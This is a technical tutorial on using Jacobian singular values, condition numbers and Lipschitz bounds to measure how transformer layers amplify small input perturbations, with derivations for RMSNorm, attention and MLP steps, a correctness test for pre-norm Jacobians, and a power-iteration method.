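# Using Jacobian singular values and condition numbers to find transformer layers that amplify input perturbations

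## What a layer's Jacobian says about small input changes

A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which revises the output of the one before. A small change to the input, such as a misspelled word or faint noise in a photograph, slightly changes what each layer receives, and the difference can grow or shrink from layer to layer. A layer's Jacobian at a given input is the matrix of derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input. Multiplying a sufficiently small input change by this matrix gives approximately the resulting change in the layer's output. The matrix's singular values are the factors by which the layer stretches or shrinks such changes in particular directions.

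When a typo, noisy pixels or a deliberate attack makes a model fail, comparing how much each layer amplifies small changes to its input is one way to find where the disturbance grows.

### The layer and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer, also called a block, has two steps. The attention step lets the vector at one position in the text use information from the vectors at other positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step applies a small conventional network to each position separately. Usually, a normalisation rescales the vector before each step.

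Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what was already there:

u = x + Attention(Norm(x))

y = u + MLP(Norm(u))

The running vector that accumulates these additions is the residual stream, and the path that carries x around a step unchanged is the skip connection. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, write the two lines as one, h + f(h), and treat each layer as a time step. Because of the skip connection, a layer whose two steps added nothing would pass on every difference at its original size, so its stretching factors would all be 1. Relative to this baseline, factors above 1 mean that differences grow and factors below 1 mean that they shrink.

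### The Jacobian and its singular values

Write f for the whole layer, x for its input and δ for a small change to that input. To first order,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ.

The entry in row i and column j of the Jacobian J is ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ, the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. If the layer's input and output are each a single vector of 4,096 numbers, J has about 17 million entries. Because of the skip connection, J = I + R, where I is the identity matrix and R is the derivative of what the layer adds to its input. *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* (2018) splits the Jacobian of an older kind of residual network in the same way.

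The singular value decomposition makes the Jacobian's 17 million derivatives easier to interpret by writing J as UΣVᵀ. The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are mutually perpendicular input directions, the columns u₁, u₂, … of U are mutually perpendicular output directions, and the nonnegative singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are on the diagonal of Σ. For each i, Jvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ, so J turns an input change along vᵢ into an output change along uᵢ that is σᵢ times as long. J therefore turns a small sphere of input changes into an ellipsoid.

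Unlike singular values, eigenvalues describe only directions that a matrix maps onto themselves, so they may not reflect amplification at all. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) has both eigenvalues equal to 1, but it stretches one direction about tenfold.

For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁³, x₂²/4) has derivatives 3x₁² = 3 and x₂/2 = 0.5 at the point (1, 1). Each output depends only on its own input coordinate, so J = diag(3, 0.5). If this were a layer with a skip connection, R would be diag(2, −0.5), so the layer would add twice any small change in the first coordinate and subtract half of any small change in the second.

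| Input change δ | Length of δ | Output change predicted by J | Actual output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the first coordinate | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0303 |
| Along the second coordinate | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0050 |
| Equally along both | 0.01 | 0.0215 | 0.0217 |
| Along the first coordinate | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The last row shows the limits of J, which describes the layer only at one input. J's predictions fail once the input change is large enough to alter the derivatives.

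Four summary numbers recur in the literature on amplification.

The largest singular value, σmax, also called the spectral norm or worst-case gain, is the greatest factor by which J stretches any change δ. It equals the maximum of ‖Jδ‖/‖δ‖ over all directions, which here is 3.

The average gain is the root-mean-square stretching of a change in a random direction. It equals ‖J‖F/√n, where n is the number of inputs and ‖J‖F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries (or, equivalently, of the squared singular values). For the example it is √((9 + 0.25)/2), about 2.15. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) gives the reasoning behind the formula. If independent Gaussian noise of variance ε is added to every input, the expected squared change in the output is ε‖J‖F² and the expected squared length of the noise is εn.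 Their ratio is ‖J‖F²/n, and its square root is the average gain. Some authors omit the square root, as in *Chaos in reason* (2026), which analyses the layers of a trained language model. The example's value would then be 4.625. Both versions rank layers in the same order at any one input, but their values are not directly comparable.

The condition number, κ, is σmax divided by the smallest singular value, so here it is 3/0.5 = 6. It measures how unevenly a matrix stretches changes in different directions. The matrix diag(0.03, 0.005) also has κ = 6, but it shrinks every change to at most 3% of its original length, so κ can mislead as a measure of amplification.

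The local Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can increase the distance between any two inputs in a region. In *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) define it for a small ball around a data point as the largest value of σmax in the ball. In the example, x₁ approaches 1.1 within a ball of radius 0.1 around (1, 1), so the constant is 3 × 1.1² = 3.63, about a fifth more than σmax at the centre. Over the whole plane there is no finite constant, because 3x₁² grows without limit. Standard self-attention also has no finite constant over all inputs, as Yudin and colleagues note, so a transformer's constant is meaningful only for a stated region.

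J is specific to one input, and averaging Jacobians across inputs can hide amplification. Suppose that a layer's Jacobian is diag(3, 0.5) on one sentence and diag(−3, 0.5) on another. Both have σmax = 3, but their average is diag(0, 0.5), with σmax = 0.5. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect in four open language models, where the singular values of the mean Jacobian differ visibly from those of the individual Jacobians. Computing the singular values for each input and then averaging them is safer.

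### Possible growth, typical growth and a changed answer

σmax indicates how much a layer can amplify a small input change, and average gain indicates how much it amplifies a typical one. No property of a single layer is enough to determine whether the model's final answer changes.

In high dimensions, a layer's worst-case gain can be much larger than its typical gain. For example, if a layer has 4,096 singular values, one equal to 100 and the rest equal to 1, its worst-case gain is 100, but its root-mean-square gain over random directions is about 1.86. Random noise usually has only a small component along the high-gain direction, but a deliberate search would find that direction.

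An adversarial attack searches for a small change to the input that makes the model give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for the resulting inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a small classifier of handwritten digits that got about 2% of test images wrong and searched for changes until it got every one wrong. The changes had an average size of 0.062 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise of size 0.06 raised the error rate only to 2.2%.

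Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a first-order explanation of such examples. Suppose a model computes a single score w·x from n pixels. If an attacker shifts each pixel by a tiny ε with the same sign as its weight, the n small contributions add up, whereas those from random shifts mostly cancel. The Jacobian of this score is the single row w, so its only non-zero singular value is ‖w‖, and its average gain over random directions is ‖w‖/√n. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, √n is 28, so a change along w moves the score 28 times as far as a typical random change of equal length.

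Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of attacks built from a single gradient as evidence that networks behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on piecewise-linear networks, where the boundaries between linear pieces can be computed exactly. The attacked images lay on different pieces from the originals, and the path towards them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction did. This counts against the explanation as Goodfellow and colleagues stated it. Attacks that follow the gradient do work, so the derivative is still useful, but the result suggests that J's prediction of the size of the output change may become inaccurate soonest along the directions that matter most.

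*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports something similar for AlexNet, an image classifier. The largest local Lipschitz constant was about a thousand times the empirical constant, and it was large only in a small neighbourhood of each image. Changing an image in the corresponding direction still fooled the network more easily than changing it in most other directions.

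Typical growth depends on which perturbations count as typical. Average gain assumes that every direction is equally likely. Pixel noise comes close to that at the input of an image model, but by the tenth layer, the earlier layers have already made some directions more likely than others. A typo fits the assumption even less well, because it replaces one token with another, or with several. This moves the input vector to a specific new point, and the change may be neither small nor random.

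Whether the answer changes also depends on the rest of the network. The Jacobian of a stack of layers is the product of the layers' Jacobians, each taken at the input that reaches that layer. The layers' worst-case gains multiply in full only if the change that each layer amplifies most comes out in the direction that the next layer amplifies most. For example, if one layer's Jacobian is diag(3, 0.5) and the next layer's is diag(0.5, 3), their product is diag(1.5, 1.5), so two layers that each have a worst-case gain of 3 have a combined gain of 1.5, not 9. Even a large change in the last layer's output leaves the answer the same if the top-scoring word or label stays on top.

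This limit applies to an early layer-by-layer comparison by Szegedy and colleagues. Using only the weights, they computed upper bounds on how much each of eight AlexNet layers can stretch an input change, and got values from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth. Together, the eight bounds allow a change to grow by a factor of roughly 790,000. Szegedy and colleagues noted that large bounds don't show that a small change can fool the network, although small bounds would guarantee that none can.

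### From untrained networks to trained transformers

Researchers first used layer Jacobians to make deep networks trainable, rather than to study input changes. Training sends an error signal backwards through the layers, and each layer multiplies that signal by the transpose of its Jacobian, which has the same singular values as the Jacobian. The signal explodes if most of those values are too large and vanishes if most are too small.

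Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, worked out the theory for simple networks with random weights and no skip connections. If the mean squared singular value of one layer is χ, then for L layers it is χ^L. With χ = 1.05 and 200 layers, a depth they used in their experiments, it is about 17,000. Setting χ to 1 keeps the length of a random vector steady on average, but some directions can still be stretched a lot. By their formula for purely linear layers with Gaussian weights, 200 layers at χ = 1 stretch one direction about 23-fold. They therefore argued for a stricter condition, dynamical isometry, under which every singular value of the whole network stays near 1. The networks closest to it learned orders of magnitude faster than those furthest from it. *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in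 a Universal Way* credits work from before 2017 with a related proposal, to keep each layer's mean singular value near 1.

In *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024) extended this analysis of untrained networks to transformers. They found that two growth rates computed from the random starting weights predicted the final test loss well.

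Most work on Jacobians in trained transformers is more recent. Fernando and Guitchounts computed exact Jacobians at every layer of three language models. Ostrow and colleagues analyse a tool from Anthropic that uses averaged Jacobians to translate a model's internal state into words. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, count how many directions the Jacobian of a whole image encoder responds to. They report that across 26 encoders this count correlates at 0.69 with an encoder's ability to tell which shape is where.

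Ranking layers is of little interest until training has made them different. In the theory of Pennington and colleagues, every layer's weights come from the same distribution, so once the signal has settled, every layer stretches changes in statistically the same way.

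## Choosing which derivative to take

Two correct programs can give different singular values for the same layer, model and text because the phrase "layer Jacobian" doesn't specify how many tokens the layer receives, whether to include the skip connection, whether to average over inputs, or which parts of the computation may respond to the perturbation. Some of these choices change σmax slightly, while others replace it with a number that doesn't measure sensitivity.

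### The layer as a product

The layer written out in the previous section is pre-norm, which means that it normalises the vector before each step and leaves the skip path alone. The chain rule gives

J = (I + JₘN₂)(I + JₐN₁).

N₁ and N₂ are the Jacobians of the two normalisations. Jₐ and Jₘ are the Jacobians of the attention and MLP steps with respect to their normalised inputs. *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) derives the same form. The right-hand factor is the Jacobian of the attention sub-block at x. The left-hand factor is the Jacobian of the MLP sub-block at u, the output of the attention sub-block. A program that evaluates both factors at x therefore computes the wrong matrix.

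Multiplied out, the product is

J = I + JₐN₁ + JₘN₂ + JₘN₂JₐN₁.

The last term is the MLP step's response to the change the attention step made. Analysing the two steps separately and adding the results would miss it. Multiplying the two sub-blocks' largest singular values gives only an upper bound on the layer's σmax, for the same reason that the combined gain of successive layers is usually less than the product of their worst-case gains.

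The original transformer was post-norm: each sub-block computes Norm(x + F(x)), where F is the attention or MLP step. Its Jacobian is N(I + J_F), where N is the Jacobian of the normalisation, so N multiplies the skip path as well as the step. *KiteNorm* (2026) proves that the spectral norm of N is at most the normalisation's learned gain divided by the standard deviation of the vector's entries. If that standard deviation doubles, the limit halves for everything that passes through the sub-block. In a pre-norm layer, the same growth would shrink only what the steps add, and the skip path would still pass changes on at full size. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) warns that this limit doesn't show that a whole post-norm layer shrinks changes, because the attention factor can be large. A σmax of 1 means something different in the two designs, so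 it is unwise to compare raw values between pre-norm and post-norm models.

The MLP step is the simpler of the two to differentiate because it handles each token separately. Llama's version multiplies two linear functions of its input z, after passing one of them through a smooth gate:

MLP(z) = W[swish(a) ⊙ b], where a = W₁z, b = W₂z and swish(a) = a · sigmoid(a).

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. By the product rule,

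Jₘ = W[diag(swish(a))W₂ + diag(b ⊙ swish′(a))W₁].

The part with W₂ holds the gate fixed, and the part with W₁ is the effect of the gate's own movement.

### What normalisation removes

Llama uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root-mean-square size of its entries. For a vector x with d entries,

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/r, with r = √(‖x‖²/d + ε),

where γ is a list of learned gains and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The input appears in the numerator and again inside r. The numerator contributes diag(γ)/r to the Jacobian. For the denominator, ∂r/∂xⱼ = xⱼ/(dr), and combining the two gives

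N = (1/r) diag(γ) (I − xxᵀ/(dr²)).

When ε is negligible, dr² equals ‖x‖², and the bracket becomes the matrix that removes the component of any change along x. That component has no effect because scaling x scales r by the same factor, which leaves x/r unchanged. Changes perpendicular to x are divided by r and then multiplied by the gains.

For x = (3, 4) with both gains equal to 1, r = √12.5, or about 3.54. A small change along (3, 4) has no effect on the output, while a small change along (4, −3) is scaled by 0.283. For x = (30, 40), that scaling factor falls to 0.028. The size of the residual stream therefore strongly affects a pre-norm layer's Jacobian, because the attention and MLP steps respond less to a change of fixed length when the incoming vector is longer.

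*The Geometry of Semantic Space* (2026) reports this inverse scaling for vectors much longer than √ε, where ε is negligible. When x is close to zero, the formula above reduces to diag(γ)/√ε. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and gains of 1, RMSNorm would then stretch every small change about 316-fold.

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token vector's entries, then divides by their standard deviation. *ReZero is All You Need* (Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that LayerNorm's output therefore doesn't change when the vector's mean is shifted or its spread is rescaled. Each of these two directions gives a vanishing singular value, so the Jacobian of a layer that processes n tokens has 2n of them.

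Their argument applies to the original post-norm layer but not to a pre-norm one. In a post-norm layer nothing bypasses the normalisation, so any change it removes is lost. The smallest singular value is therefore practically zero, and the condition number is enormous or infinite regardless of σmax. In a pre-norm sub-block, the skip connection preserves both shifts of the mean and changes along the normalised vector. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* reports that LayerNorm removes a shift of the mean exactly but multiplies a change along the normalised vector by a shrinkage factor. With ε in the formula, this factor is tiny rather than zero.

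### The two parts of the attention Jacobian

An attention head computes, for each token i, a score sᵢⱼ for every token j that it may use. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights Pᵢⱼ that sum to 1. The head's output for token i is the weighted average of the tokens' vectors, multiplied by a matrix V. With zᵢ for the normalised vector of token i,

sᵢⱼ = zᵢᵀAzⱼ and outᵢ = V Σⱼ Pᵢⱼzⱼ,

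where A is a learned matrix. A layer runs several heads in parallel and adds up their results.

Now change every zⱼ by a small δⱼ. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, give a formula for the resulting change in the output, which in this notation is

δoutᵢ = V Σⱼ Pᵢⱼδⱼ + V Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ᵢ)δsᵢⱼ,

where z̄ᵢ is the weighted average Σⱼ Pᵢⱼzⱼ and δsᵢⱼ = δᵢᵀAzⱼ + zᵢᵀAδⱼ.

The sum containing δⱼ directly is the value term, which is the change in the output when the weights stay fixed and only the averaged vectors move. The sum containing δsᵢⱼ is the pattern term, which is the change in the output caused by shifts in the weights. A change to token i, whose output is being computed, or to any token j it attends to can shift the weights.

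The value term can be large even when the attention weights don't change. If 100 tokens all put their full weight on the same token, a change in that token's vector appears in all 100 outputs, and the norm of the combined change is √100 = 10 times that of the original change, before multiplication by V. If all scores are instead close to zero, every token receives nearly the same average. Bachlechner and colleagues note that attention on its own then has only d non-vanishing singular values out of n × d. The skip connection restores some of the information lost in averaging.

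The pattern term depends on how far apart the tokens' vectors are and on how the attention weights are spread. If one weight is 1, then zⱼ − z̄ᵢ is zero for that token, Pᵢⱼ is zero for the others, and the pattern term vanishes. The derivative of the softmax with respect to its scores is the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the list of attention weights. Its largest singular value is 1/2 when two tokens share the weight equally but only 1/n when n tokens do. Yudin and colleagues use such properties of the softmax derivative to bound the local Lipschitz constant of attention more tightly than earlier bounds, which depended only on the sizes of the weight matrices and inputs. They also use their result in training.

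### Why attention has no global limit, and what normalisation changes

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that no finite constant limits how much dot-product attention, the standard kind, can stretch a change over all possible inputs. The proof is easy to follow when each token is a single number. The output for token i is then Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ, with scores a·xᵢxⱼ for some non-zero constant a. Put token i at zero. All its scores are zero, its n weights are all 1/n, and the derivative of its output with respect to its own value is

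a × (variance of the n inputs) + 1/n.

The variance can be as large as one likes, so the derivative can be too.

For three tokens with values 0, 10 and −10 and a = 1, the variance is 66.7 and the derivative is 67. Moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to about 0.67. This shifts the weights slightly towards the token at 10 and away from the one at −10, and because those two are far apart, the average changes a lot. With neighbours at 100 and −100, the derivative is about 6,667. Kim and colleagues show that adding bias terms doesn't prevent this growth, and they extend the proof to vectors and to several heads.

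They also note that a finite constant exists if the inputs stay within a bounded region, though it depends on the size of the region. Normalisation imposes such a bound because its gains limit how long each token's vector can be afterwards. The example with one token at zero and others at 100 therefore can't occur inside a trained model that uses RMSNorm, unless a residual vector is almost exactly zero.

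Castin and colleagues worked out how large the constant can be. With RMSNorm, they move the gains into the weight matrices so that every token's vector has length 1. For n tokens, a single head's Lipschitz constant is then at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²(4n + 1) + n),

where ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ are spectral norms. In masked attention, where each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, (n + 1) replaces (4n + 1). If both norms are 1 and there are 100 tokens, the bounds are about 39 and 25. They grow roughly as √n, and Castin and colleagues construct inputs that show this growth rate for sequences of realistic length.

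They apply the bound for unit-length vectors directly to normalisation and attention taken together. But projecting a vector x onto the unit sphere has its own Jacobian, with norm 1/‖x‖, so a bound measured from the residual stream has to include that factor. A layer with short residual vectors can therefore amplify perturbations by more than the attention bound alone.

Castin and colleagues cut passages of *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles into sequences of 2 to 100 tokens and measured σmax of the attention step in BERT and GPT-2. On this real text, σmax usually grew more slowly than in the worst case, at about n^(1/4) for n tokens, which doubles it between 6 and 96 tokens. In pretrained GPT-2, however, it sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because longer sequences had larger vectors after normalisation. A ranking that measures one layer's σmax on short texts and another's on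 long ones therefore reflects differences in text length as well as differences between layers.

### One token or the whole sequence

A layer that processes n tokens of dimension d has n × d inputs and n × d outputs. Its full Jacobian is an n × n grid of blocks, where block (t, s) is the derivative of the output at token t with respect to the input at token s. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) indexes its Jacobians by token and compares, among others, the diagonal blocks, where the input and output tokens are the same. Normalisation and the MLP step act on each token separately, so their own Jacobians are zero outside the diagonal blocks. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) shows this explicitly for LayerNorm. Only attention connects different tokens, and in models with causal masking all blocks with s later than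 t are zero.

For 100 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, the full matrix would have about 168 billion entries. *Chaos in reason* calls a direct computation "memory-prohibitive" and works one sub-block at a time. A less computationally demanding shortcut is to give the layer only a single token's vector, as Fernando and Guitchounts did for Llama, OLMo and Gemma.

The shortcut reduces computation, but it also changes the function. With one token, the softmax has only one score, so its output is always 1. The weighted average z̄₁ then equals z₁, and the pattern term is zero. Attention reduces to Vz₁, a fixed matrix applied to the normalised input, and contributes only VN₁ to the Jacobian. The query and key weights, which normally determine where attention goes, have no effect.

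In Kim and colleagues' one-dimensional example, a token at zero has a derivative of 1 when it is alone and 67 when it has neighbours at 10 and −10. Trained models with normalised inputs won't usually show so large a gap, but the single-token calculation wouldn't reveal it if they did.

A single-token Jacobian can't capture how one token disturbs another. A misspelling in the fifth word affects the prediction after the twentieth only through the off-diagonal blocks of the full-sequence Jacobian, and a single-token Jacobian has no such blocks. It is still usable for studying the MLP step and the value matrix, but for typos, inserted words or adversarial suffixes it omits the effect on other tokens.

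Some choices lie between the two. The diagonal block at token t, computed with all the other tokens present but held fixed, keeps the part of the pattern term that runs through token t. The row of blocks for the last token gives the sensitivity of that token's output, which the model uses to predict the next word, to changes anywhere in the text. Since each block or row is part of the full Jacobian, its σmax can't exceed the full matrix's. This bound need not hold for the single-token Jacobian, which isn't a block of the full Jacobian except at the first token of a causally masked model, where the token can attend only to itself.

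### With or without the skip connection

Measuring how much of a change reaches the next layer requires J, because R = J − I leaves out the part carried by the skip connection.

The largest singular values of R and J = I + R differ by at most 1, because the identity's singular values are all 1. This difference hardly matters when σmax(R) is 50, but when σmax(R) is of order 1, the two measures can rank layers in opposite orders. Suppose one layer has R = −0.9I and another has R = 0.5I. The first layer has the larger σmax(R), but its J is 0.1I, so it shrinks every change to a tenth of its length. The second layer has J = 1.5I, so it enlarges every change by half.

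For the average gain there is an exact relation when the layer has d inputs and outputs:

‖J‖F²/d = 1 + 2 tr(R)/d + ‖R‖F²/d.

Here tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries. If it is near zero, the layer's typical gain is above 1 however small R is. A layer can shrink typical changes only if tr(R) is sufficiently negative, which means that what it adds partly cancels the incoming change. You can't detect this from R's singular values alone, because R and −R have the same ones.

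### One input or an average

The previous section showed that averaging Jacobians before taking singular values can hide amplification. The skip connection makes this easy to overlook. For example, if a layer has R = +B on half of all inputs and −B on the rest, the average of R is zero and the average Jacobian is exactly I, as if the layer did nothing. But if B has a σmax of 5, the layer's σmax is between 4 and 6 on every input.

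Averaging can only lower the result, never raise it. The spectral norm of an average is at most the average of the spectral norms, and for the Frobenius norm one can say how much disappears:

average of ‖J‖F² = ‖J̄‖F² + average of ‖J − J̄‖F²,

where J̄ is the mean Jacobian. The lost part is the variation of the Jacobian across inputs. A layer that reacts very differently to different texts loses more than a layer that treats all texts alike, so the loss isn't a constant factor that would leave a ranking intact.

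The mean Jacobian instead describes what a layer does consistently across inputs. Fernando and Guitchounts compute condition numbers from the Jacobians of individual inputs and eigenvalues from the mean Jacobian. Readers of this and similar studies need to check which kind of Jacobian each reported number comes from.

### The detached Jacobian

Some published "Jacobians" of language models aren't derivatives of the model in the ordinary sense. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) computes what it calls a detached Jacobian. Before differentiating, Golden freezes the denominator of each normalisation, the output of each MLP gate and the attention weights at the values they take on the given text. The frozen model is linear in the input, and multiplying the resulting matrices by the input vectors reproduces the original model's output with a relative error of about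 10⁻⁶ in single precision. A later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports an error below 10⁻¹³ in double precision.

The ordinary Jacobian predicts how a small perturbation changes the output, even though multiplying it by the input doesn't reproduce the output. For example, the derivative of x² at x = 3 is 6, and 6 × 3 = 18, while the output is 9. Freezing one of the two factors at 3 gives the function 3x, whose slope of 3 does reproduce the output, since 3 × 3 = 9. But moving x from 3 to 3.01 raises x² by 0.0601, and the true derivative predicts an increase of 0.06, while the frozen one predicts 0.03.

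Freezing drops part of the true Jacobian in each part of a layer. Frozen RMSNorm has the Jacobian diag(γ)/r, which lacks the factor that removes the radial direction, so it wrongly predicts that lengthening x will lengthen the output. Frozen attention keeps the value term and drops the pattern term, and the frozen MLP keeps the part of Jₘ with W₂ and drops the part with W₁. For a gate with a = b = x at x = 2, raising x by 0.01 raises the output by 0.0395. The true derivative predicts an increase of 0.0394, while the frozen one predicts 0.0176.

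Freezing can thus make a layer look more or less sensitive than it is, so ranking layers by detached singular values might differ from ranking them by sensitivity in ways that are hard to predict. Golden says that the detached Jacobian holds only at the exact input and changes greatly a short distance away. He uses it to find which words a model's internal directions correspond to. Earlier, *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) froze attention weights and normalisation denominators to divide a model's output into shares contributed by each input word. This use requires shares that add up to the output, and freezing these factors provides them.

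### A test that every pre-norm Jacobian should pass

The way normalisation ignores scale leads to a simple check on a computed Jacobian. Write h for the input of a pre-norm sub-block, with the vectors of all tokens stacked into one long list, and write the sub-block as

g(h) = h + F(Norm(h)),

where F is the attention or MLP step. Multiply h by a number c slightly larger than 1. If ε is zero, Norm(ch) = Norm(h), and so

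g(ch) = ch + F(Norm(h)).

The only thing that has changed is the skip path. Differentiating both sides with respect to c at c = 1 gives Jh on the left, by the chain rule, and h on the right. Hence

Jh = h.

The sub-block's Jacobian must map the sub-block's own input to itself. The argument uses no property of F, so biases, positional encodings and the number of heads make no difference. Each token is normalised separately, so a stricter condition also holds. Scaling one token's vector should change that token's output by the same amount as its input and leave the other tokens' outputs unchanged. LayerNorm allows a further test, in which adding the same small number to every entry of a token's vector should add that number to every entry of that token's output and change nothing else.

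The constant ε makes Jh differ slightly from h. For a single token, the RMSNorm formula gives Nh = [ε/(m + ε)] Norm(h), where m is the mean square of the entries of h. Ali and colleagues derive the same factor for LayerNorm, written as 1 − Var/(ε + Var), in their analysis of how explanation scores pass through it. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and m = 1, the factor is about 0.00001. If m is 10⁻⁴, which is possible where residual vectors are short, the factor is about 0.09, and the mismatch is visible even in a correct program. Comparing Jh − h with JFNh, where JF is the Jacobian of F, distinguishes this effect from a bug.

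The result of the multiplication also helps to identify a matrix of unknown origin:

| Matrix, for one pre-norm sub-block | Result when multiplied by h, with ε negligible |
|---|---|
| True Jacobian J | h, the sub-block's input |
| J − I | zero |
| Detached Jacobian, in a model without biases | g(h), the sub-block's output |

The test applies only to sub-blocks. In a whole layer, the attention sub-block's Jacobian maps x to x, but the MLP sub-block's Jacobian preserves its own input u, which generally points in a different direction. The test doesn't apply to post-norm models. It also doesn't apply to the arrangement x + Norm(F(x)), which Bachlechner and colleagues also tried, because F receives the unnormalised vector in that arrangement. A mean Jacobian will usually fail the test too, since each input has its own h.

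Passing the test also does not prove that the computed Jacobian is correct. N removes the change along h before it reaches F, so the test gives the same result whether or not the derivative of F is right. A program that differentiates the normalisation correctly but wrongly freezes the attention weights would pass, as would one that uses a single token where the whole sequence was intended. To detect errors in the derivative of F, one can add a small random change δ to h, rerun the sub-block and compare the change in its output with Jδ.

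## Computing the singular values

The amount of computation depends mostly on whether a program has to write out J in full. This is possible for one token but usually not for a passage of text. For a passage, the program can still find σmax and the average gain by multiplying J by chosen vectors.

### The full matrix

Automatic differentiation, which is used to compute gradients when training neural networks, can produce J one row or one column at a time. A backward pass from one output gives a row, and a forward pass that tracks a change in one input gives a column. For one token of width 4,096, J has 16.8 million entries, which take 4,096 passes to compute and about 67 MB to store as 32-bit numbers. *Chaos in reason* computes exact Jacobians for MLP steps and normalisations by running many of these passes in parallel on a GPU. A standard SVD routine then returns all 4,096 singular values.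 The computation this routine needs grows with the cube of the width, so doubling the width multiplies it by about eight.

For each of Llama's 32 layers, Fernando and Guitchounts computed 1,000 single-token Jacobians, one per text sample, and a full SVD of each. That makes 32,000 matrices and about 131 million derivative passes for one model. Storing every matrix would take 2.1 TB, but a program can reduce each one to its singular values before computing the next.

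A sequence of 512 tokens has 2.1 million inputs and as many outputs. Its J has about 4.4 trillion entries, which would take up 17.6 TB and require 2.1 million passes to compute. The row of blocks for the last token alone has 8.6 billion entries (34 GB) and requires 4,096 backward passes. *Model-Aware Regularization For Learning Approaches To Inverse Problems* (2020) reports a similar memory limit for image models, where the Jacobians of just 10 samples filled 16 GB for a convolutional network.

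### Products with J and its transpose

A Jacobian-vector product (JVP), Jv, is the first-order change in the output when the input changes by v. Forward-mode differentiation finds it in one pass by computing the rate of change of every intermediate value along with the value itself. When the layer multiplies a by b, the pass also computes the product's rate of change, ȧb + aḃ, where ȧ and ḃ are the rates of change of a and b.

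A vector-Jacobian product (VJP) is Jᵀu. It is ordinary backpropagation, started from u instead of from the gradient of a training loss. Computing either product takes a small multiple of the compute needed to run the layer once, and the program never stores J.

Some software offers only backward passes, but *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) points out that these are sufficient. Jᵀu is a linear function of u, so backpropagating v through that function gives Jv. *Robust learning with implicit residual networks* (2019) computes JᵀJv, which the next method uses, as the gradient of ½‖Jv‖² with respect to v.

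### Power iteration for the largest value

Power iteration multiplies a vector by JᵀJ again and again until it lines up with the input direction that J stretches most.

1. Draw a random vector v with the shape of the layer's input, and divide it by its length.
2. Compute u = Jv with a JVP. Its length s = ‖u‖ is the current estimate of σmax.
3. Compute w = Jᵀu with a VJP.
4. Stop if ‖w − s²v‖ is less than 0.01s² and the run has completed a minimum number of iterations.
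5. Otherwise, replace v with w/‖w‖ and return to step 2.

This works because the starting vector is a mixture of J's right singular vectors, c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … , and multiplying by JᵀJ multiplies each coefficient cᵢ by σᵢ². Each iteration therefore multiplies the ratio c₂/c₁ by (σ₂/σ₁)², and the later ratios cᵢ/c₁ shrink at least as fast. The error in s depends on the squares of these ratios, so each iteration eventually multiplies it by (σ₂/σ₁)⁴.

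For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 2) has singular values of about 2.5616 and 1.5616. If the starting vector is v = (1, 0), the first iteration gives u = (2, 0), s = 2 and w = (4, 2). Dividing w by its length gives the second v.

| Iteration | v | s | σmax − s | ‖w − s²v‖/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0000 | 0.5616 | 0.500 |
| 2 | (0.894, 0.447) | 2.4083 | 0.1532 | 0.276 |
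| 3 | (0.743, 0.669) | 2.5370 | 0.0245 | 0.110 |
| 4 | (0.666, 0.746) | 2.5581 | 0.0035 | 0.041 |
| 5 | (0.634, 0.773) | 2.5611 | 0.0005 | 0.015 |
| 6 | (0.623, 0.783) | 2.5615 | 0.0001 | 0.006 |

Here (σ₂/σ₁)² is 0.37 and (σ₂/σ₁)⁴ is 0.14, and the last two columns settle into shrinking by about those factors.

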